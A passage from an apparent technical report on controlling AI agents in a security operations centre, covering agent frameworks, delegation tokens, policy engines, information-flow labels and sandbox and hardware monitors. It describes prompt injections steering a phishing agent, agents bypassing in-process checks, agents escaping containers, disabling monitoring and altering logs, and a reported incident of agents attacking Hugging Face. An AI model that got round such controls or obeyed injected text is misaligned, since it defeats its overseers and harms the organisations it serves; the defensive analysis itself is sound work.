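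The code runs this way because live objects work only inside one process, and code in a separate sandbox would receive copies. Furgale and colleagues prefer to keep the live objects and put the whole agent inside OpenShell. This software applies security policy at the system level, where NVIDIA says the agent can't reach it. Using OpenShell limits damage to the host but might not fix the problem with the phishing agent. The agent needs a connection to the endpoint system to do its job, and a sandbox that permits the connection won't necessarily distinguish an approved isolation from an unapproved one.

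A better design would remove `endpoint` from the class. `isolate_laptop` would send a request to a separate service, which would hold the credential and look up the approval itself. The logs could stay in the agent as live objects because reading them changes nothing, though the agent should have access only to the records it needs. The test in the class would then serve mainly to give the model a quick, clear refusal.

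So the class format helps most against honest mistakes. An agent trying to follow the procedure will call `isolate_laptop` and stop when the method holds the request. The format does much less against prompt injection or an agent that pursues its task beyond its scope, because the agent may then look for a way around the method.

### What the test results measure

Models use the NOOA interface well. Furgale and colleagues report 4,309 passes in 4,400 test runs (97.9%) on tasks such as calling methods, handling errors and returning the right kind of value. On six families of harder tests, with long batches and several dependent steps, models passed 254 of 300 runs (84.7%). The test with 50 texts had the lowest pass rate, 62%. Larger models passed 93.9% of the harder runs and smaller ones 70.8%, a gap that matters for a SOC hoping to save money by running a small model on long alert queues.

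NOOA also did well on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent examines a codebase, finds a known vulnerability and proves it by producing an input that triggers it. With GPT-5.5 as the model and no network access, the NOOA agent solved 86.8% of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex solved 64.9%. Codex reached 83.5% when it had network access and extra instructions on how to submit answers, so the first comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of NOOA. The researchers also ran a rule-based check over the records of the NOOA runs to confirm that the agent hadn't looked up the vulnerabilities or the benchmark online. This makes the score more credible, though such a check finds only the forms of cheating that its rules describe.

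The CyberGym agent makes good use of ordinary code to check its model's findings. NVIDIA describes three checks that every finding had to pass: the program crashed, the crash matched the reported vulnerability, and it happened again on a rerun. The model couldn't get credit just by declaring success. Such checks work well on results, which count only if the harness accepts them, but less well on actions, because an agent with a second route to the endpoint system can act without going through the harness.

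Requiring agents to submit a proper result may also stop them from giving up early. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the OpenCode harness ended a run whenever the model replied without a tool call, and 77% of its failed runs with GPT-5.5 ended within ten steps. The NOOA agent had to submit a root cause, supporting evidence and a command to verify its work. It scored higher than OpenCode at every setting tested, although another simple harness, PI, beat it with GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning setting (75.3% against 73.0%).

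All these results measure ability rather than safety, since none of the tests included a malicious instruction in the agent's data or measured how often the agent went beyond its scope. If anything, an agent that can find and trigger vulnerabilities needs tighter control.

The most relevant safety evidence comes from a different experiment, in which 25 NOOA agents each played an unfamiliar puzzle game for the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The rules barred them from the internet, the games' source code and one another's work, and several layers of isolation enforced this. Furgale and colleagues scanned the agents' activity 18 times and found no leaks. One agent tried to search the file system, but the check on model-written code blocked it. The researchers documented a gap in that check, which no agent used, and relied on the operating system's restrictions as a backup. The evidence is limited because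 the researchers audited their own experiment and the agents were playing games, not reading text from an attacker. The results still support the case for putting the main barrier outside the agent's program.

### What other frameworks provide

Most teams build agents with better-known frameworks, which already include some of what NOOA offers. Furgale and colleagues compared 14 of these frameworks in July 2026 by reading their documentation and code.

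| Framework | Check on the result | How the model acts | Useful for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOOA | Typed inputs and results | Python code on live objects | Ordinary methods, searchable history |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Typed final result | Tool calls, with optional code and command line | Hooks and tracing, plus data that the model never receives |
| LangGraph with LangChain | Typed result on request | Tool calls, with an optional command line | A graph of steps with typed state and conditional branches |
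| Claude Agent SDK | Result in a set format on request | Command line and other tools | Hooks at ten kinds of event, a way to interrupt runs, optional rollback of files |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Typed result on request | Tool calls, with optional code in a sandbox | Typed workflows, and only plain data crosses the sandbox boundary |

A hook is a piece of the developer's own code that runs at a set point, such as when the agent starts a tool call. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework succeeded by Microsoft Agent Framework, appears only in the researchers' comparison of memory systems. It automatically saves the agent's memories in a database that people can't edit directly, which makes the memories harder to review than NOOA's single file.

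In this comparison, NOOA is the only framework with all six features the researchers looked for, which isn't surprising because they chose the features and scored their own product. The scores cover how a model works with a framework, but not the framework's approval or permission controls.

Some of the features that lower a rival framework's score are useful for governance. Microsoft's framework does not pass live objects into its sandbox, which loses points for convenience but would keep a live `endpoint` connection away from the model's code. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer can keep a credential in data that the model never receives, so the model has to request each isolation as a separate tool call. A LangGraph developer can place the approval test in a branch that the agent must pass before it reaches the isolation step. All three benefits disappear if the agent also has a command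 line with access to the credential.

NOOA is more open than the Claude Agent SDK, because the engine that runs Claude's agents isn't open source. A reviewer can read the whole NOOA harness but has to rely partly on Anthropic's documentation to understand the SDK. NOOA can also let the model inspect and manage its own context and history if the developer switches this on. A SOC has good reason to leave it off, since an agent's overseers may later need that history as evidence.

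### Agentic Redux and its proof

A stricter approach is to let agents only suggest changes, which a central component accepts or rejects. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proposes such a design, called Agentic Redux. Sterling calls the central component the "meta-agent", but it is ordinary code that works through a checklist and doesn't use a language model to judge proposals.

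The design addresses a problem that arises when several agents work at once. Sterling gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either purchase, but if both agents check it before either one buys, they overspend by $5,000. Database engineers call this write skew. In a SOC, two agents on separate tickets might each isolate a different one of the company's two sign-in servers after checking that the other was still running, which would leave the company with no sign-in server.

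In Agentic Redux, each agent receives only the part of the shared record that its job requires. The meta-agent can read the whole record and takes proposals one at a time. It works out how the proposed change would alter the record, then tests the result against a list of invariants, which are rules that must always be true. "At least one sign-in server is online" would be an invariant. If every rule holds, the meta-agent makes the change. If one fails, it either rejects the proposal or escalates it to a person. It logs each decision as one entry, including the broken rule if there was one.

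Sterling's main theorem is that if the record satisfies every invariant at the start, it always will, whatever the agents propose and in whatever order. The proof is by induction. If the record that a proposed action would produce satisfies every invariant, it becomes the new record. Otherwise the current record, which already satisfies them, stays in place. The record is therefore valid after every step. This holds even if a prompt injection controls every agent, because malicious proposals have to pass the same tests as any others.

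The guarantee is strong because its assumptions are strong:

- **Agents can only propose.** In the mathematics, an agent takes in its part of the record and outside responses, such as a model's answers, and produces a suggestion. It has no side effects. An agent that runs its own code with a live connection to other systems, as a NOOA agent can, doesn't fit this description.
- **The rules are right.** If an invariant fails to express the SOC's real policy, the system will faithfully enforce the wrong policy. Sterling has a human expert describe the field of work and then lets a language model derive the invariants from that description, so someone needs to check them carefully.
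- **The record matches the world.** The harness has to record outside events correctly, and Sterling leaves the harness out of the proof. If the record wrongly shows a sign-in server as online, the meta-agent may allow the isolation of the only one that works.
- **The surrounding software works.** The proof covers a mathematical model of the design. A programming error in the real system could break the guarantee, and Sterling recommends a separate monitoring layer for this reason.
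- **People follow the rules too.** A human reviewer who handles escalated cases may approve a change that breaks an invariant. The guarantee extends to this version only if every human decision respects the invariants, and the proof assumes that all activity stops while the person decides.

The theorem also covers only safety, meaning that the record never breaks a rule. A system that rejected every proposal, and so got no work done, would satisfy it. Sterling provides example code for medical billing and for disclosing software vulnerabilities, but doesn't report how the design performs in daily use. Sterling also estimates that a language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and mentions finding errors in earlier versions. The argument for the main theorem is short enough to check by hand, so this is less of a concern than the theorem's assumptions.

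For the phishing agent, a useful invariant would require human review before a ticket closes as harmless if the record contains a successful login from an unusual country soon after the email. That would catch some of the wrong closures that a permission check misses, but only if the login is in the record, and an agent that searched the wrong hour wouldn't have put it there. Another invariant could require an approval for each isolated laptop. The proof would guarantee that the record never shows an unapproved isolation, but an agent with its own connection to the endpoint system could still take a laptop offline without changing the record.

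## How are an agent's permissions set and its actions checked?

An agent with its own connection to the endpoint system can bypass any rule in its own code, so a SOC has to control what that connection permits. The SOC does this by giving the agent an identity with limited permissions and having software outside the agent check each action before it runs.

### Whose login does the agent use?

A SOC can run Microsoft's phishing agent, the product in Bono's trial, under an existing user account or a new identity created for the agent. Microsoft recommends the new identity because it keeps the agent's access limited and easier to manage.

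An agent that uses a person's account can do everything that person can do. If a senior analyst can disable any account in the company, so can the agent. The logs record both of them under one name, so an investigator may be unable to tell which of them disabled the wrong account. The SOC also can't lock out the agent without locking out the analyst.

A separate identity solves these problems but can bring back an older one, which is excessive and long-lived access. Most organisations treat non-human identities as service accounts, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Developers create a long-lived credential, put it in a configuration file and give it permanent permissions that nobody reviews. A phishing agent with such an account would appear under its own name in the logs, but it would have far more access than one ticket requires, and anyone who stole the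 credential could use it for months.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends separating an agent's identity from its authority. The identity is a cryptographic document that proves which agent is making a request, and the identity system replaces it every few minutes. The authority comes from a delegation, a token that lists the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted tools and kinds of action, the places it may send data, a budget and an expiry time. In the phishing case, the identity proves that the request comes from the phishing agent, and the delegation proves that the analyst on duty authorised it to work on this ticket until, say, 10:30.

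### From the analyst to the tool

Suppose the phishing agent passes the log search to a smaller, cheaper agent. Authority then moves from the analyst to the phishing agent, then to the search agent, and finally to a single call to the log system.

| Holder | Permitted actions | Limits | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Read email and logs, isolate laptops, disable accounts | Any employee | End of shift |
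| Phishing agent | Read email and logs, isolate a laptop, disable an account | The laptop and account in this ticket | After 30 minutes |
| Search agent | Search login records | This account, last seven days | After 5 minutes |
| Call to the log system | One search | The exact query | When the search ends |

Each row's permissions are a subset of those in the row above, a property that security engineers call attenuation. Handovers therefore can't add permissions, however many there are. If an attacker's text in a log entry took over the search agent, that agent still couldn't disable an account.

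Common login standards don't enforce narrower permissions each time one agent hands a task to another. OAuth 2.0, which many online services use to let one program act for a user, has a token exchange that can record who acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't calculate a smaller scope at each handover. *AIP* (2026) proposes a token that does carry narrowing permissions and grows by 340 to 380 bytes with each handover. Checking a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds in one programming language and 0.189 in another, so the check adds little delay.

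It is harder to decide whether one permission is narrower than another. Access to one account is obviously narrower than access to all accounts, but it's unclear whether "respond to incidents" in the ticketing system is narrower than "write" in the endpoint system. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) says attenuation requires an agreed ordering of scopes, which differs from one field to another. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so software can't reliably reject a delegation that widens them. A SOC can write an ordering for the few tools its own agents use, but that won't help when an agent delegates to another company's agent.

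Every agent in the chain also has to prove its identity. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result showing that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent downstream.

### Taking authority back

When an analyst cancels a misbehaving agent's delegation, whether the agent stops depends on how the tools check its token. A tool that can verify the token without contacting another system may keep accepting it until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that tokens carrying their own permissions suit agents better than access lists held by each service, but it leaves revocation as an open design question.

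Short token lifetimes limit the damage but are not enough. An agent that disables one account every five seconds could disable all forty in 200 seconds, well before a five-minute token expires. The token therefore also needs a limit on how many accounts the agent can disable.

Revocation is faster if the agent never holds the credential. *AI Identity* describes a vault that stores the credential and gives the agent only a handle, a reference that is useless elsewhere. When the agent presents the handle, the vault either makes the call itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call. The SOC can cut the agent off by canceling the handle.

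Work already under way can continue after an agent is cancelled. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent designs, notes that a helper agent can keep running after its parent has changed plan, and that a stored copy of data can remain after access to the source is lost. Cancelling the phishing agent should therefore cancel the search agent's authority too, unless another ticket relies on the search agent. VERA, one of the designs surveyed, lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authority remains valid.

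### Choosing the permissions

The simplest way to set an agent's permissions is a fixed list for each type of ticket. This list is easy to review, but it gives the agent the same access for simple cases as for difficult ones. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that instead derive permissions from a trusted description of the task, or select the permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan.

Permissions based on a plan are only as narrow as the plan. The phishing agent could confirm the foreign login by searching one account's records, or by sending the whole company's login records to an outside analysis service. Either would work, but the second would disclose everyone's data to another company. Least privilege therefore requires a plan that needs little access, as well as permissions that fit it. A person should also set an upper limit on permissions that the agent can't change, since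 a model that has read a misleading email may propose a plan that needs too much access.

### The three requirements of a reference monitor

Permissions have no effect unless something enforces them. The classic account of how to do so comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that a malicious user could write a program to get around the operating system's controls, and an agent that writes and runs code could do the same. The study proposed what engineers now call a reference monitor, a component that decides on every attempt to use a protected resource. It has to meet three requirements:

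- It sees every action, so the agent has no other route to the endpoint system.
- The agent can't tamper with the monitor, its rules or its records.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The `isolate_laptop` method in the earlier phishing class is small but fails the other two requirements, because the model's code runs in the same program and can bypass it. A separate service that holds the credential can meet all three. A language model that judges each action can't meet the last requirement, because nobody can predict how it will respond to every request.

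Anderson also doubted two popular shortcuts: adding security to a finished system, and hiring a team to attack a system and treating their failure as proof that it was secure. The study concluded that if the attackers fail, the system's security is still unknown. That is a good reason for caution about *AIP*'s report that its tokens withstood all 600 attacks in its own tests.

### One tool call, from request to receipt

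Suppose the phishing agent has found the foreign login and wants to disable the employee's account. With a separate checking service, the call would go like this:

1. **Request.** The harness turns the model's output into a structured request with the action, the account, the ticket number and the agent's delegation token.
2. **Rule lookup.** The service confirms that the token is genuine, current and valid for this account. It then finds the rules for disabling accounts. In this SOC, an agent may disable one account per ticket, and anyone who runs the payroll needs an analyst's approval on payroll day.
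3. **Decision.** The service can allow, refuse or hold the request. It's payroll day, so it holds the request and asks an analyst, who approves.
4. **Execution.** The service checks again that nobody has revoked the token, then disables the account with a credential that the agent never receives.
5. **Receipt.** The service stores the request, the rules it applied, the decision, the approver and the result, so that an auditor can check them later.

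The wait for approval creates a risk that the action will change between the decision and the execution. For example, if the request identifies an account only by an email address, someone could reassign that address before the action runs. Zhou and Zhang describe two designs that address this risk. ZTAC identifies the exact target before the decision and confirms at execution that the action reaches it. SUDP ties a person's approval to a standard description of the operation, and a separate custodian carries out only that operation.

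If every action must pass through a checking service, a failure of that service can stop all the agents. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) say in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the system must block all actions during such a failure wherever regulation requires guarantees. A SOC that follows this advice needs a manual way to isolate laptops, because otherwise an attacker could crash the service to delay containment.

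### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, from April 2026, announced seven open-source packages. The central one, Agent OS, is a policy engine that intercepts each of an agent's actions before it runs. It attaches to the extension points of existing frameworks, such as LangChain's callbacks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. Administrators write the rules in a simple configuration format or in the policy languages Rego or Cedar. Other packages give agents cryptographic identities, score their trustworthiness from 0 to 1,000 and provide a kill switch.

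Attaching the check to the framework is convenient, but it works only if the agent always acts through the framework. Callbacks usually run inside the harness, so an agent with a command line and a working credential could act without triggering one. The phishing class had the same weakness. Microsoft says that no single security layer is enough.

Microsoft's announcement reports that 99% of policy decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds and that the packages have more than 9,500 tests, but it includes no results against attackers. Microsoft bases its claim to address all ten of the main agent risks listed by OWASP, a security non-profit, on matching each risk to a feature. The feature for hijacked goals is a classifier that estimates an agent's intent, and its estimates can be wrong. The trust scores reflect past behavior, so an agent could earn a high score on months of routine tickets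 before it encounters its first prompt injection.

### AgentBound

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, start from the problem that an agent can have permission to do something its owner wouldn't want. A customer service agent may have permission to issue refunds up to a set amount, for instance, but that doesn't settle whether a particular refund needs a manager's consent. Their framework, AgentBound, is a separate service between authorisation and execution. (The survey by Zhou and Zhang covers a different system with the same name.)

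AgentBound checks every action against three sources. The delegation determines whether the agent has the authority to take it. A "constitution", which the owner writes and signs, contains rules about when to act and when to ask. A "site action contract" describes what the action does to the target system, including whether it is reversible. Each source leads to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. In the phishing case, the delegation would permit disabling the account, but the constitution would require a review on payroll day, so an analyst would have to approve. An analyst's approval can't override a denial based on the delegation, so it can't widen the agent's authority.

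The framework also covers agents that run on a schedule with nobody present, such as one that looks for unused accounts every night. The owner signs a long-term delegation that can't be used directly to perform any action. Each night, the service uses it to issue a short-lived delegation tied to the latest version of the constitution. If the owner changes a rule in the afternoon, the change applies that night.

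AgentBound assumes that every action passes through the service, that nobody has stolen its signing keys and that the rules are good. It doesn't detect prompt injections, though it can stop the resulting action if a rule covers it. A rule based on the model's stated confidence would be poor, because an attacker may be able to manipulate that number. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark that counts how many forbidden actions get through, but they haven't published any results, so the framework's effectiveness is untested.

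### AAGATE and KYA

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) puts the check in the network. It runs the agents in Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of programs and the connections between them. One component, the Tool-Gateway, handles every web request, database query and file operation, and network rules prevent anything else from reaching the outside. The agent gets a short-lived credential for each purpose. If it wrote code to avoid a framework's callbacks, that code would still have to go through the gateway. This comes closer to Anderson's first requirement than Microsoft's approach does, as long as the network rules have no gaps.

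AAGATE does less well on the requirement to be small. Besides the gateway, it has a shadow agent that reviews plans before they run, another agent that can trigger a kill switch, and a language model that translates regulations into policy code. Someone would have to check that translation as carefully as Sterling's invariants. Huang and colleagues call the design a "testable blueprint", which is a fair description because the design alone isn't evidence that the controls work.

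*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), short for "Know Your Agents", requires each action to pass three checks: the user's login and role, the policy on the action, and the roles that may use the tool. Customers can tighten the default settings but can't loosen them. If an agent delegates to another agent that then misbehaves, KYA can also count the misbehaviour against the first agent, so an agent can't keep a clean record by leaving risky work to others.

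In tests run by Quadri's company, which built the product, KYA detected 89% of 1,200 attack attempts generated with two standard testing tools, missing about 130. Detecting an attack is easier than stopping it. KYA handled around 1,800 operations a second. Like AgentBound, it assumes the operator's keys are safe.

### Why rules on single actions aren't enough

The phishing agent needs permission to read emails from outside and to disable an account, so a rule that checks each action separately will allow both. But if the agent requests to disable an account straight after reading an outsider's email, without looking at anything else, it may be following an instruction in that email. The SOC should hold the request, and it can recognise the problem only from the order of the steps.

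Kaptein and colleagues express this as a function that scores each proposed action:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is the path (everything it has done so far in the task), s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break a particular policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The function doesn't cover prompt instructions, because they make violations less likely but can't prevent them. It must return the same probability for the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat the decision.

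A crude path rule for the phishing agent would hold any request to disable an account once the agent has read text from outside. But the agent starts every ticket by reading such an email, so this would hold every request. A better rule also looks for independent evidence:

```
when the agent asks to disable an account:
    if it has already disabled one on this ticket: refuse
    if it has read outside text, and no login record
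        shows a sign-in to this account from a new country: hold
    otherwise: allow
```

The service should take the login record from the log system, not from the agent's summary, because an attacker who only writes a persuasive email can't create that record.

The service can keep a few facts about each run, such as whether the agent has read outside text and how many accounts it has disabled, instead of rereading the whole history each time. The shared record matters when several agents are involved. If forty tickets each have their own agent, a limit of one account per ticket would still allow forty disabled accounts, while a shared counter could stop the agents after four. But the counter has to be up to date. Kaptein and colleagues say their implementation updates the shared record with a delay and may miss violations when many agents act at once.

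An agent's path also includes human approvals, so the rule has to specify which approval counts. One example policy from Kaptein and colleagues lets a high-risk agent take an external action if a human approval appears anywhere earlier in the run. If that policy were applied literally, an analyst's approval to isolate a laptop would also allow the agent to disable the account. A SOC should instead require approval of the specific action and target.

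A further difficulty comes from combining several scores. The framework calculates the probability that an action breaks at least one policy as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If five policies each give a score of 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, which might be enough to block an action that no single policy would block. The formula treats the policies as independent, so if all five scores reflect the same fact, such as an unfamiliar sender, the real risk may be much closer to 10%. Kaptein and colleagues admit that current scores are severity ratings that nobody has tested against real violation rates. Most practical policies need only a yes or no, which avoids much of the problem with combining scores.

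Their paper contains no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, the company that develops the implementation. In that product, the agent calls the policy engine before each step, so the guarantees depend on the harness making this call every time. The method can also miss what happens inside a script if the engine treats the whole script as one step. The authors also assume that agents don't plan around the rules, which they call a fragile assumption. *SARC* (2026), a related framework, also focuses on checks during the run and adds a queue for human decisions that takes account of how long an action stays reversible.

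### Labelling data by origin

A path rule can record that the agent has read an outside email, but not which of its later decisions the email influenced. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft in which one kind of label marks data as trusted or untrusted and another lists who may read it.

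When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. A summary of a trusted login record and an untrusted email is untrusted. If one file is open to analysts and HR, and another to analysts and finance, only analysts may read a summary of both. FIDES applies two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision came from trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it.

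With simple labelling, the phishing agent could never disable an account, because all the model's output would be untrusted once the email entered its context. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. If the model needs information from the email, it queries a separate model that has no tools. The designers can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves no room for hidden instructions.

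Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and a set of planted attacks. No attack that broke the policies succeeded against FIDES or against a basic agent with the same policies, so the security came from the policies. The hidden variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

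| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, the policies halved the basic agent's completion rate, from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger model, the advantage of FIDES doubled from 8 to 16 points. Both models are old, and current ones would probably handle the variables better. But some of the loss doesn't depend on the model's ability, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent.

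The security result also depended on very good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a SOC doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will write to. Even a single login record can mix trusted and untrusted data, because the sign-in system generates the time while the visitor's software supplies the browser name.

Triage poses a special problem for this approach because a yes-or-no answer can be the whole verdict. Costa and colleagues reason that such an answer is unlikely to carry an attack, which makes sense when the question is whether an email asks for a meeting. But when the phishing agent uses the separate model to judge whether an email is harmless, an attacker who misleads that model can change the verdict without sending the main model any instructions. The agent should therefore use the email only to decide what to look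 up, and base its verdict on records that the sender couldn't write.

### Keeping the rules useful

Any new rule can block legitimate work, and it's hard to predict how much. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running the rule in a mode that only logs what it would have done. If the payroll rule would have held 30 requests in a month and analysts judge 28 of them legitimate, the SOC can refine the rule before it delays any real containment. A month with few logged holds is weaker evidence, because the kind of attack the rule is for may not have occurred.

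Rules also go out of date. Suppose the SOC buys new endpoint software that calls the command to isolate a laptop "quarantine". A rule that requires approval for "isolate" no longer matches the command. If the system refuses any action that no rule covers, the agent can't isolate laptops to contain an attack until someone updates the rules. If it allows such actions, the agent can isolate laptops without approval and nobody may notice. Refusing is safer, but someone then has to update the rules quickly.

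In designs where the strictest rule wins, such as AgentBound, a forgotten rule from last year's office move would keep blocking an action even if newer rules permitted it. Staff who often run into such rules may go back to letting the agent use someone's login. Giving each rule an expiry date, as Zeltser does for each row of the autonomy matrix, would force someone to review it. Kaptein and colleagues also advise recording the version of the rules with each decision, and warn that tools for finding conflicts in large sets of policies don't yet exist.

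Even well-maintained rules can allow an action that is wrong in context. After the finance employee's holiday login, the agent's request to disable her account could pass every check in this section, because a trusted record shows a sign-in from a new country. The SOC could add the company's leave calendar as another trusted source and hold the request when the calendar shows she is away. That would fix this case, but the request could still pass if she were travelling for work and nobody had updated the calendar.

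## What contains an agent when the checks around it fail?

Policy checks fail if an agent finds another route to the endpoint system or changes the software that does the checking. A SOC therefore needs limits around the agent as a whole, in places the agent can't easily reach.

### Three places to put a limit

The easiest way to stop the phishing agent from connecting to outside websites is to add a few lines to the harness that check each address against a list. But if the model's code runs in the same program, it can bypass this check, just as it can bypass the approval test in the phishing class. The harness also can't track what happens when the agent starts another program. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites NVIDIA's security guidance, which calls controls at this level insufficient for that reason.

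The limit is stronger when the operating system enforces it. Its core, the kernel, handles every request to open a file or a network connection, so a rule there also covers scripts the model writes and any programs those scripts start. To get around the rule, the agent has to exploit a flaw in the kernel or a mistake in its configuration. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers, which share the machine's kernel, and from virtual machines, which have their own. Some agents then disabled monitoring and altered logs.

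A monitor is better protected if it runs on a separate processor with its own memory and operating system. An agent that takes over the server would still need to find another flaw to attack that processor. Engineers call this kind of monitor "out-of-band". Because it is further removed from the agent, the monitor has less information about what the agent is trying to do.

| Where the limit runs | What it can see | What it misses | How an agent could defeat it |
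|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The tool call, the ticket and the approval | What a script does once it starts | Run code that skips or changes the check |
| The machine's operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The reason for an action | Exploit a kernel flaw or a gap in the configuration |
| A separate processor | Traffic leaving the server, and parts of its memory | The reason for an action, and traffic that takes another path | Find an unwatched path or a flaw in the monitor |

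None of the three knows that the finance employee is on holiday.

Abdollahi and colleagues propose a compromise that doesn't need a second processor. They put the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines on one computer. The chip keeps the two apart even if the agent takes over the computer's main operating system, and all the agent's file and network requests go through the supervisor's machine. In their prototype, file access lost less than 15% of its performance, but network throughput fell by 51–70%. The network slowdown would hardly affect an agent that sends short log queries, but it would matter for one that copies whole disks. These measurements come from a development board that only approximates the intended hardware.

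### OpenShell and Sentry

NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform combines the operating-system and separate-processor layers. The company announced it on 28 September 2026, after several AI labs reported that agents had escaped their test environments. NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform to a web browser, which runs each page in its own sandbox instead of relying on web developers to behave well. On 21 October the company followed with the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a blueprint for running the platform on its own servers.

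The software layer, OpenShell, is open source, and NVIDIA describes it as having four parts. A sandbox holds the agent. A supervisor checks each outgoing request and keeps the real passwords and keys, which it adds to a request only after the checks pass. A gateway manages many sandboxes and their policies, and a policy prover uses formal logic to determine what a policy would permit.

*Steerability via constraints* (July 2026) describes the supervisor as part of the sandbox, but by November Abdollahi and colleagues describe the two as separate, for example in different containers. Separating them makes the supervisor harder to tamper with, though an agent that takes over the host may still reach both.

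Here is a simplified policy for the phishing agent, which doesn't use OpenShell's exact format:

```
files:    read the case folder; write only to this ticket's folder
network:  log-search program -> company log system (read only)
          ticket program     -> ticketing system (read and write)
anything else: refuse
```

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell blocks every outgoing network connection unless the policy lists the destination, the port and the program making the connection. A script that the agent has just written therefore can't connect using the permission given to a log-search program.

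The hardware layer, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's network traffic. NVIDIA (2026) puts it on the server's only path to the language model. This position is useful because the agent needs the model to choose each step. Within Sentry, DOCA Tower decrypts the agent's traffic and compares its requests with rules, and DOCA Argus reads the server's memory from outside. For the older BlueField-3, NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) lists what Argus can report, including new processes, some suspicious network connections and digital fingerprints of running programs. Sentry can also use AI models to look for unusual behaviour in the agent's messages, whereas *Steerability via constraints* notes that OpenShell doesn't analyse message content with machine learning.

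A company can use OpenShell without Sentry. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* explains that OpenShell can be extended to Arm and Intel computers, but Sentry needs supported NVIDIA hardware.

### One forbidden connection

Suppose a prompt injection in the phishing email leads the agent to write a script that sends the employee's login records to an outside website.

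1. The script tries to connect. The sandbox's only way out leads to OpenShell's checking software, so ignoring the usual network settings doesn't help.
2. OpenShell compares the destination, port and program with the policy. The website isn't listed, so OpenShell refuses the connection and shows the request to an operator.
3. The operator rejects it. Approval would have opened the website to the agent until someone destroyed the sandbox, not just for this one connection.

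Now suppose the agent has escaped from the sandbox and controls the server, so it can avoid OpenShell altogether.

4. The script tries again. Its traffic reaches the BlueField-4, where Sentry compares the request with its own rules and blocks it.
5. Argus may also detect an unknown program running outside the sandbox. Sentry can then quarantine the agent by cutting its connections.

NVIDIA documents the OpenShell steps in enough detail for a customer to reproduce them, and anyone can read the code. The account of the Sentry steps relies on NVIDIA's description of the design. Those steps also depend on the server having no second network connection, which a SOC should check for itself.

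### What NVIDIA claims

IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) gives NVIDIA's two main performance claims: Sentry stops an agent that tries to leave its boundary "in milliseconds", and it increases the number of agents a system can run by up to 20%. The announcement includes no measurements for either.

The speed claim is unclear about when timing starts. Sentry could plausibly block an unlisted website in milliseconds, since it only has to compare an address with a list. Recognising that an agent is misusing a website it is allowed to visit could take minutes, and quarantining the agent quickly after that doesn't undo what happened in the meantime.

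The capacity claim probably comes from moving security work off the server's main processor, which NVIDIA presents as an advantage of BlueField. If so, a 20% gain means the old security software used about a sixth of the server's capacity (1 ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 1.2). A company with lighter security software would gain less. The figure is about cost and doesn't measure whether Sentry contains agents.

An NVIDIA vice president made a bolder claim about the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Justin Boitano, quoted in ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, said the platform "could have stopped the breach" if labs had used it early on to test models. That's possible, but nobody has shown it. According to Redwood Research, many of the agents had misused an internal service that OpenAI provided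 for them, so the outcome would have depended on how OpenAI restricted that service. NVIDIA also isn't neutral, because it sells the hardware and has since bought Hugging Face.

### What the tests show

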